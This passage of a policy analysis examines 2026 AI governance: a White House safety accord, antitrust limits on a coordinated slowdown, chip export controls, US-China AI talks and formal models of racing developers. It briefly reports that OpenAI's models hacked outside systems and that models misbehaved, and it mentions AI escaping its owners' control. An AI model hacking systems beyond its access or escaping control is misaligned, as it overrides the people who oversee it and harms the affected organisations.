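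The administration did not ignore the safety incidents that had alarmed Amodei. On 29 September Trump and the heads or senior executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies building frontier models:

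1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking systems it was not meant to touch.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that hears from all of them.

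The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The accord creates no legal duties, though it leaves room for later laws. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

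The third layer, which resembles Amodei's own first step of letting outside evaluators into the company, is the useful part for him. The accord does not limit how fast anyone may build or penalise a company that signs and then does nothing. The case for self-policing also looked weak that day, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

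### The antitrust obstacle

To police themselves, companies have to talk to one another, and American law restricts what competitors may agree to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements outright, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. Sharing a test for dangerous biological knowledge would probably pass, but an agreement to improve products more slowly looks more like limiting output.

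In his September essay, Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Four consumers filed a class action on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, seeking triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that their complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or secret witnesses. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew the conduct was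 risky, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent.

The plaintiffs may well lose. They have to prove that the three companies agreed to slow down, and the companies could have worked together on safety without such an agreement. They also have to show that customers were harmed, even though Anthropic and OpenAI both released record-setting models in November. But a lawsuit can discourage cooperation even if it fails. A contributor to Lawfare, a law and security site, argues that antitrust risk, both real and perceived, discourages laboratories from working together, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

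Few people outside the companies want Congress to grant them an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion, but Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, called it the first public sign of how the administration saw the idea. By the time Law360 published *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that went beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Critics of big technology companies, who usually disagree with the administration, agree with it on this issue. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

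The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected answers from antitrust experts of varied politics, and nearly all opposed a special law. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the 1978 National Society of Professional Engineers case, in which the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers should be allowed to ban competitive bidding because price competition would make buildings less safe. But most welcomed guidance from the agencies, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge their plan.

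Guidance would probably be enough for joint testing and incident reports. It is a weak basis for a shared speed limit, since new officials could withdraw it and it would not stop private lawsuits. The White House accord doesn't help much either, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' approval gives competitors no immunity unless a statute authorises it. It would be safer for Congress to set the limit itself, because companies that each obey a law have not conspired with one another. One of the Chamber's experts recommended regulation of this kind instead of an exemption, and Amodei suggested something similar in his November outline. But Leicht thought in September that Congress was unlikely to act in time.

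### Whether an entente exists

The controls on chipmaking tools are the closest thing to an entente, and the allies were slow to join them. The United States imposed its controls in October 2022. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines that September. Dutch ministers had said beforehand that they would not simply copy American rules. The MATCH Act's 150-day deadline for much wider restrictions is roughly half the time the allies took to adopt the first ones. Setting a deadline at all suggests that Congress does not expect the allies to act voluntarily.

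Dutch and Japanese reluctance is understandable, since ASML and Tokyo Electron sell heavily in China and both governments fear retaliation. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Chinese officials had warned Japan against further limits on servicing chipmaking machines, and that Toyota worried about losing access to critical minerals. In 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker. Beijing blocked exports from Nexperia's factory in China, carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended their order within two months.

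On safety, other democracies have begun to act without the United States. France and Canada were among six countries that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The American government did not sign, although Anthropic and OpenAI did and their strategies depend on American leadership.

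Three weeks later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will pursue it through its 2027 G20 presidency. China and Russia belong to the G20, so the compact would be an attempt to include rivals. It might serve Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, but it cannot be the coalition that denies those governments chips.

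A working coalition would give allies early access to the best models, help against cyberattacks, and a say in common safety tests. Few of them could build a frontier model alone. But they fear depending on a supplier that can cut them off, and the June shutdown gave them a reason to. Lutnick's letter applied equally to a hospital in Germany and a laboratory in Beijing, because both were foreign. The Biden administration's unenforced diffusion rule had already put some NATO members, including Poland, in its second tier. Amodei wants coalition members to "freely share chips", which neither administration was offering to all of America's allies.

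The United States holds together the arrangement for restricting chipmaking tools partly by pressure. It has this leverage because ASML's machines contain American parts, which bring them within reach of American export law. The arrangement may be enough to hold back China's chip factories, but it gives other countries little of the shared benefit that was supposed to make them want to join.

### Who checks the leader

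The case for a democratic lead depends on democracies using powerful AI better than autocracies would. Amodei does not take this for granted. In his June essay, he says that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to "either governments or companies", and he wants checks on the power of both.

The safeguards he wants coalition members to adopt would fill specific gaps in American law. For autonomous weapons, he suggests giving a court or legal review panel an off switch, or training the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. In January he suggested that protecting civil liberties might even require a constitutional amendment.

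The Pentagon dispute shows why the gaps matter. Allowing "all lawful purposes" restricts the government only as much as the law does. Amodei says that agencies can lawfully buy data about Americans from private companies and analyse it, and AI would let them infer intimate details about millions of people from it. Anthropic tried to close that gap by contract and lost the customer. One can reasonably object that an unelected company should not decide how an elected government defends the country. But if contracts are the wrong place for such limits, Congress has to set them, and it has not done the things on Amodei's list.

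Contracts also leave out a lot. The Decoder pointed out in January that Anthropic supplied Claude to classified networks through partners including Palantir, whose software immigration officers use to track down migrants. This breaks none of Amodei's stated rules, but a company that follows them can still give a government more power at home than he would like.

The companies have proposed less to restrain themselves. Amodei cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and says the industry should go further. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) explains how the trust would work after the company sells shares to the public. The trust elects a majority of the board, and its members may not directly own the company's stock. On almost everything else, a single share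 controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. This protects Anthropic's mission from impatient investors but gives outsiders little protection from the founders. OpenAI relies on democratic institutions, but this helps only in countries where those institutions already work, which excludes the Emirates.

Foreigners have the weakest protection. Amodei's domestic safeguards mostly cover Americans, and he would let democracies use AI against autocracies in ways he would not allow at home. He also doesn't explain who would hold the United States, the coalition's strongest member, to the coalition's ban on AI-powered repression. In principle, the Netherlands could refuse to supply chipmaking machines and Taiwan could refuse to supply chips. But either would find it very hard to refuse, because Taiwan relies on American weapons and the Netherlands relies on NATO.

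## Whether China will hold back or bargain

Anthropic and OpenAI need China to accept falling behind. Beijing would have to avoid stealing the leading models, sabotaging the data centres that run them, cutting off the minerals chipmakers use, attacking or blockading Taiwan, and launching a crash programme of its own. It has already done some of these things on a limited scale, and its rare-earth controls helped win concessions from Washington. China also says it wants to cooperate on AI risks, but it is unlikely to agree to a deal that keeps it permanently behind. President Trump has agreed to a hotline and a dialogue but has shown little interest in going further.

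### What China would have to refrain from

Theft is the danger the two companies take most seriously. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that joins them into supercomputers while secretly working with two Chinese companies. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reported that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, breaking into a few.

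Neither case involved the weights of a frontier model, which would be much more valuable. Stealing the best American model would eliminate China's lag, at least until the next American release. But China would still need chips to run it, and the United States, with about seven times as much compute, could run several copies for every Chinese one. On security, the companies do not rely only on Chinese restraint. Altman put it first on his 2024 list of what a democratic coalition needed, and Amodei wants compulsory standards.

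They say much less about sabotage. In February 2024 American and allied agencies warned that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had got into the networks of American power, water, transport and communications companies and stayed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis. Beijing denies it. Data centres depend on power and cooling, so the same access could be used for the kind of sabotage that the theory of MAIM predicts. Anthropic's paper on 2028 treats Chinese hackers inside Western infrastructure as a danger that would follow from losing the lead. It does not consider that China might use that access because the lead was growing.

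China's strongest proven leverage is its control of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, motors and, in small amounts, chipmaking equipment. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets made with them, and some American and European car plants soon had to stop production. That October it announced much wider rules, under which foreign companies would have needed Beijing's permission to export some products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Officials would have judged applications involving advanced chips or AI with military uses case by case.

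These rules were nearly a copy of American chip controls, which also apply to goods that foreign companies make abroad. Beijing suspended them under that autumn's truce with Washington. The truce was due to end in November 2026, but the two governments extended it by two months, according to WPLG's *The Latest* (2026). China can therefore bring the rules back at short notice.

OpenAI's proposed reserve of rare earths would help for a while, but replacing Chinese refineries takes years. Amodei wants export controls to widen the American lead over the next three to five years, so the United States would be pressing China hardest while still dependent on Chinese refineries. In Anthropic's good scenario, the lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on trade, but Beijing also had considerable leverage in 2025.

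Taiwan is the most dangerous case. TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, most of them in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A Chinese blockade would cut off American developers from most of their new chips. Export controls may slightly weaken one of China's reasons for restraint, because China cannot legally buy the best AI chips TSMC makes, so it has less to lose if production stops. But it still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan, and its other losses would be enormous.

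China held live-fire exercises around Taiwan in December 2025, but its leaders explain their position on the island in terms of sovereignty and do not mention AI. In September 2026 Xi Jinping asked Trump to oppose Taiwanese independence, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs report *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). When they met again in November, Trump said only that the United States "does not support" independence, the traditional American wording, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Anthropic expects a large lead to deter aggression in general, but it does not explain how the lead would survive the loss of the Taiwanese chip factories it depends on.

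China has also started something like a crash programme, though in chipmaking. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, some of them formerly of ASML, had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine. People involved compared the effort to the Manhattan Project. The machine had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. American export controls have made success more valuable to Beijing, though they did not start China's drive for its own chips. If the engineers succeed around 2030, it will be too late to affect Anthropic's scenario for 2028 but early enough to shorten the lasting advantage that Anthropic hopes will follow.

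### What Beijing wants from AI

China's main AI policy focuses on using the technology. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI+" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The plan targets 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, but sets no date for human-level AI.

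In April 2023 the Politburo, the group of about two dozen officials at the top of the Communist Party, told the country to take the development of general AI seriously and guard against its risks. The Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, so the Politburo was not necessarily calling for AI that matches human intelligence. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, had been less ambiguous a month earlier, when he proposed giving the field the same priority that China once gave its nuclear weapons and first satellite.

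Some companies are more ambitious still. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called general AI a starting point and said the ultimate aim was a superintelligence that could improve itself. Wu was also justifying Alibaba's heavy planned spending on data centres to investors, and American executives talk the same way for the same reason.

The strongest evidence that China's government is not racing to superintelligence is how it has handled foreign chips. When Washington let Nvidia resume H20 sales in the summer of 2025, Chinese officials urged companies not to buy them. In September the internet regulator told the biggest technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports signs that the government would make customers keep using Huawei's products and use foreign chips only to fill gaps. A government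 that expected superintelligence within two or three years, and believed the winner would dominate the world, would want every Nvidia chip it could get. Beijing seems to have accepted slower progress in AI to help its own chip industry.

Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect China to win if American companies slow down misread China's capabilities. The missile gap was a belief, common in Washington in the late 1950s, that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellites later showed it had only a handful. The comparison shows how fear of a rival can grow without much evidence, but it understates China's position. Chinese models are a few months behind American ones, and anyone can download and test them.

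Beijing is competing hard for industrial strength and independence from American suppliers, but does not appear to have bet on reaching superintelligence soon. That could change quickly. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 transformed American spending on science within a year, and an American AI system that obviously outclassed everything in China might have a similar effect in Beijing.

China's international proposals would give it a large role in writing the rules. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, which would rule out Amodei's entente. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation headquartered in Shanghai. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for shared rules and technical standards in July 2026. Poorer countries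 have reason to like these ideas, because Washington usually offers them access to American products.

In some ways China already restricts AI at home more than the United States does. Since 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering most chatbots to the public, mainly to keep them from producing political content the Party dislikes. An official safety framework published in September 2025 also discusses loss of control. Both measures give some support to Amodei's expectation that the Party will limit AI to protect itself. But checking what a chatbot says about subjects such as Tiananmen does not test whether it could escape its developer's control.

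It is also unclear whether Beijing would keep an international promise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says the Chinese government has long wanted an AI dialogue, but that its willingness "to make and abide by robust international commitments on AI safety is low". A sceptic could respond by insisting on inspections, which would have to cover American laboratories as well.

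### The reaction to Amodei's essay

When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, China's commerce ministry described his essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". As Stan observes, the ministry treated a chief executive's blog post as though it were White House policy. Amodei's company was in court against the US government at the time.

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, published criticism from three researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, called the proposal groundless and hostile. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who works on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that if AI decides national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company is no longer an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".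 Anthropic is poorly placed to object to this argument, since it has told Washington much the same thing about chips and models.

These three are a poor sample of Chinese academic opinion, because a state newspaper chose them. Eleven days earlier, Xiao had sounded more open in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). He argued for practical cooperation alongside competition, and found it remarkable that the two governments had held no official AI talks for more than two years while incidents involving frontier systems multiplied. Someone who holds both views may well welcome an AI safety deal but reject one that Anthropic designed to keep China behind.

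### Bargaining from ahead

Anthropic says the prospects for safety talks are best when the United States has a large lead. This makes some sense, because a country that is far behind has less hope of winning and more reason to settle, and the leading country can offer more without losing its lead.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a pacing agreement that puts it "permanently in second place". They want the US government to be ready to threaten "throttling" (cutting off what China's AI industry needs) to push China towards a deal that binds both countries.

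An equal slowdown would lock in the American lead, even though it sounds fair. Suppose China is eight months behind and both countries agree to develop AI at half speed. The gap in capability would stay the same, but China would need 16 months to reach the current American level. If they instead agreed on a ceiling at that level, China could catch up in eight months at its normal speed. Beijing would prefer the ceiling. The United States would give up its whole lead in models, but not its lead in compute. A higher ceiling would let American developers advance a little further first, and Washington might accept it more readily.

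A threat to throttle China's AI progress could make China accept worse terms, because it would compare them with being throttled instead of with its present position. But such a threat works only if China can escape it by agreeing. Amodei wants to keep the export controls even while coordinating with China on safety, so they would give China no reason to slow down. The US could use the controls as a bargaining tool only if it were willing to relax some of them.

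That would be a hard choice for Anthropic, whose whole forecast of a longer lead depends on tight controls. It may soon be hard for the president too, since the chip bills before Congress would limit what he could offer. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes the government as facing the same choice, between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of controls on chips and compute. It calls a middle path more likely than either. A muddled middle path could be the worst basis for bargaining if Beijing believed neither Washington's threats nor its promises.

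China can also respond to a threat with one of its own. In April 2025 American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 per cent. Beijing responded with tariffs and its first licence requirements for rare-earth exports, and the two governments agreed a truce the next month. In 1975 the Soviet Union also resisted trade pressure, cancelling its trade agreement with the United States after Congress made normal trade conditional on freer emigration. Goldstein and Salib's threat might still work better than these did, because China cannot yet replace the best American chips, while it could find other buyers for many of the goods subject to tariffs.

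### The nuclear comparison

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work and inspect every country, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was running, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. To Soviet leaders, the plan looked like a promise to stop before they had a bomb, while the Americans kept their bombs for the time being and would always know how to build more. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

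The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in 1972. One limited missile defences, and the other froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. By then the Soviet Union had about 1,600 land-based missiles to the Americans' 1,054, but the United States had more warheads and better technology. Neither country was clearly behind, so both could accept a freeze.

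These two cases only slightly favour Goldstein and Salib over Anthropic. The Baruch Plan might have failed even if both countries had had bombs, because Stalin was very unlikely to let foreign inspectors travel freely around the Soviet Union. He had also ordered a crash nuclear programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan.

The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is a better example for Anthropic. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and Moscow signed anyway. It could because the treaty left both countries free to test underground and build as many weapons as they liked. The treaty dealt with a shared danger, radioactive fallout, without holding the Soviet Union in second place. If AI follows the same pattern, a large American lead need not prevent agreements on incident warnings or safety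 tests, but it would make an agreement on pacing much harder.

SALT I also shows how a limit can shift competition to something it doesn't cover. It capped launchers but not warheads, and both countries responded by fitting several warheads to each missile. A limit on training compute might similarly lead developers to look for better algorithms or use more compute to run the finished models.

The comparison with nuclear arms control fails in several ways. The Soviet Union took about 25 years to get from the Baruch Plan to rough parity, while China trails in AI by months, so the balance could change during a negotiation. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't measure what a model can do. A cap on missiles also didn't deprive anyone of new medicines or profitable products.

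The biggest difference between AI and bombs favours cooperation, because an AI system could escape its owners' control. One that escaped in California could do damage in Shanghai. If Beijing took that danger seriously, it would gain from an American slowdown even while China was behind.

Some people in Beijing draw a different lesson from the Cold War. *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an opinion article in Townhall, recounts its writer telling a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow took more than ten years after the Cuban missile crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

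### The 2026 summits

The two governments had made one earlier attempt at AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, China sent political and foreign-policy officials, while the United States sent technical experts led by two officials. One of the two, Tarun Chhabra, later spoke for Anthropic in the Senate. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that China treated the dialogue partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, whereas Washington saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. Later that year, Xi and President Biden did agree that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

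Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing. The governments published more modest terms after the visit. They agreed to exchange views on AI's "risks and benefits", with another round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" wherever Beijing writes "AI".

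An incident hotline could be useful. If a swarm of American AI agents broke into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was an accident or an attack by the US government. An early call from Washington might stop them from retaliating. A hotline doesn't require either country to give up a lead, and it doesn't require much trust. The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other very little when they set one up in 1963.

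The governments still had to settle how the channel would work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public documents did not specify who would staff it, which incidents each side had to report, or what should happen after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one country might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, also expected the dialogue to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's summary listed neither.

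Trump had little enthusiasm for going further. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed, according to The New Indian Express' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The day after Xi left, he dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and rejected closer work with China. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, in remarks that ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reprints. Anthropic argues that a large lead makes China readier to negotiate, but it overlooks the effect on Washington, where Trump treated the lead as a reason not to work more closely with China.

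Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), said the United States and China each want to avoid a catastrophe. But both have said how much AI matters to them in global competition, which she thought makes it very difficult for them "to take aggressive action together".

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Trump acknowledged that the technology could do harm and needed careful management, but opposed any global regulation that might stifle it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions no such agreement, and EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism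 in the foreign ministry's account. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips took effect the same day.

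## Whether the lead would be spent on safety

Even if China neither catches up nor attacks, a lead makes AI safer only if the developers who hold it slow down and use the time well. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their work after their own models misbehaved, but only for weeks at a time. Neither can slow down by the full length of the US lead over China, because each company's closest rival is another American company.

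### How racing teams trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple model of why developers might skimp on safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

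A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. When *e* is 0 it does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team then chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with µ set to 1. At that value, the largest possible gap in capability is worth as much as abandoning all precautions.

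| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility makes every case safer. Adding teams makes every case in the table more dangerous, but it can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and µ is large, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks.

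Surprisingly, the teams are safest when they know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team will take risks to catch up if it knows it is weak, and will cut precautions to stay ahead if it knows a rival is close behind.

In the case where every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins. It sets its safety level at Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. This is a small version of Amodei's buffer argument, since a bigger lead results in more safety. But only the lead over the nearest rival counts, and with *n* teams it averages µ/(*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five halves the average lead.

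The model is much simpler than a real AI race. In it, teams choose their safety level once, so they can't react to an accident or learn from safety research. They also can't copy one another, and no government sets rules. Each team minds losing to any rival equally, although an American developer probably minds losing to another American company less than losing to a Chinese one.

These omissions matter most for the result about knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might agree to take more precautions, but do not model how the teams would check on one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. The older result is therefore a weak argument against Amodei's outside evaluators, who are meant to let companies verify one another's restraint.

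Some experimental evidence supports the idea that competition itself produces risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants' general appetite for risk did little to explain their choices. Unsafe development could persist even when participants faced a substantial risk themselves, because whether safety was worthwhile depended on what their rivals did.

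### A follower that learns from the leader

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a race between two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Each month, the follower's own research closes the gap by a fixed amount *a*, and diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader, closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap. If the leader stops when it is ahead by *G*, the follower catches up in ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)/δ months.

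Diffusion is fast at first and slows as the follower runs out of things to learn, so the last part of the gap takes longest to close. In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. For both figures to be true, about 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress has to come from diffusion. Gan took the 12 months from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so that percentage is not a measurement of China's dependence on American work.

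In the same example, a 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 per cent to 29 per cent. A pause by both countries cuts it to 27 per cent, so the leader gets nearly all the benefit of the first year without an agreement. But these figures hold only if the danger from both countries' AI ends as soon as one of them finishes. Otherwise, even a 24-month pause by both leaves the risk at 79 per cent, because the follower goes on to build the same technology with less safety research behind it.

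### How much delay a lead buys

A rougher calculation gives the delay a leader can gain by slowing down until its rival catches up. Suppose the leader is *L* months ahead, measured at its old pace. It slows to a fraction *s* of that pace, and the rival moves at *v* on the same scale, with *v* greater than *s*. The gap shrinks by *v* − *s* each month, so the lead is gone after *L*/(*v* − *s*) months. In each of those months the leader falls 1 − *s* months behind its old schedule, so the total delay is *L*(1 − *s*)/(*v* − *s*) months.

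If the rival keeps its full pace (*v* = 1), the delay equals the lead, *L*, no matter how much the leader slows. A developer with a six-month lead could stop for six months or run at half speed for a year, and the delay would be six months either way. If the leader runs at half speed and the rival slows to three-quarters speed, the same lead lasts 24 months and allows a delay of 12 months.

The important factor is how much the rival slows compared with the leader. The table covers the range of most 2026 estimates of China's lag.

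| Lead at the start | Delay if the rival does not slow | Delay if it slows half as much as the leader | Delay if it slows three-quarters as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. No lead in the table is long enough for that unless China slows down too. The figures also hold only if the leader uses up its whole lead and ends up level with its rival. If the US government insisted on staying three months ahead, a six-month lead would allow only half as much delay.

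Chinese developers distil American models, so an American slowdown would probably slow them too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. It concludes that the United States can gain "at most a year or so" without China's cooperation, which is only the bottom of Amodei's range. The slowdown in China would come late, because its developers could keep copying existing American models for a while. The gap would therefore shrink fastest in the first few months, when politicians would be most nervous about it.

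Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because he puts more weight on compute. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. On those figures, an American company could work at a little over half speed and still keep up with China, so a slowdown would not have to end when the lead ran out. This is plausible, but distillation could bring Chinese models almost level. Parrack's estimate is therefore better evidence that the United States could avoid falling behind than that it could stay well ahead.

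It also matters when a developer uses its buffer. The AI Futures Project would save most of it for the later stages of recursive self-improvement, when the risks are greater and more capable AI systems can help with safety research. Those stages could be short. In Gan's example, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists, and covers the second half of that distance in about three months. A developer that had already used up its lead could not slow down then. But there is good reason to use some of the buffer early to improve American companies' security, because China could otherwise steal the model that the buffer was supposed to protect.

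Extra time does not guarantee extra safety work. A company that trains fewer new models could use the spare chips to serve more customers. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use perhaps 25 per cent of their compute for safety research and to publish the results, so that they gain little by passing off ordinary research as safety work.

### Who holds the buffer

No single company controls a national lead. If OpenAI paused development for three months, China might still be behind, but Anthropic and Google would probably take many of OpenAI's customers. All three companies could reason this way and keep developing at full speed. The United States would then stay ahead of China, but none of them would use the lead for safety.

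In Gan's model of competing companies, which gives rough estimates, three companies racing one another take 18 months to get through the dangerous period and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint profits, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 per cent. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the risk would fall to 57 per cent. One company's restraint would therefore reduce the risk by about a quarter as much as the common rule.

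The direction of these results is more believable than their size. The 75 per cent risk is an assumption, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that companies would choose to spend half their compute on research. The model can explain how competition might cause such a race, but not how much of the real race is due to competition.

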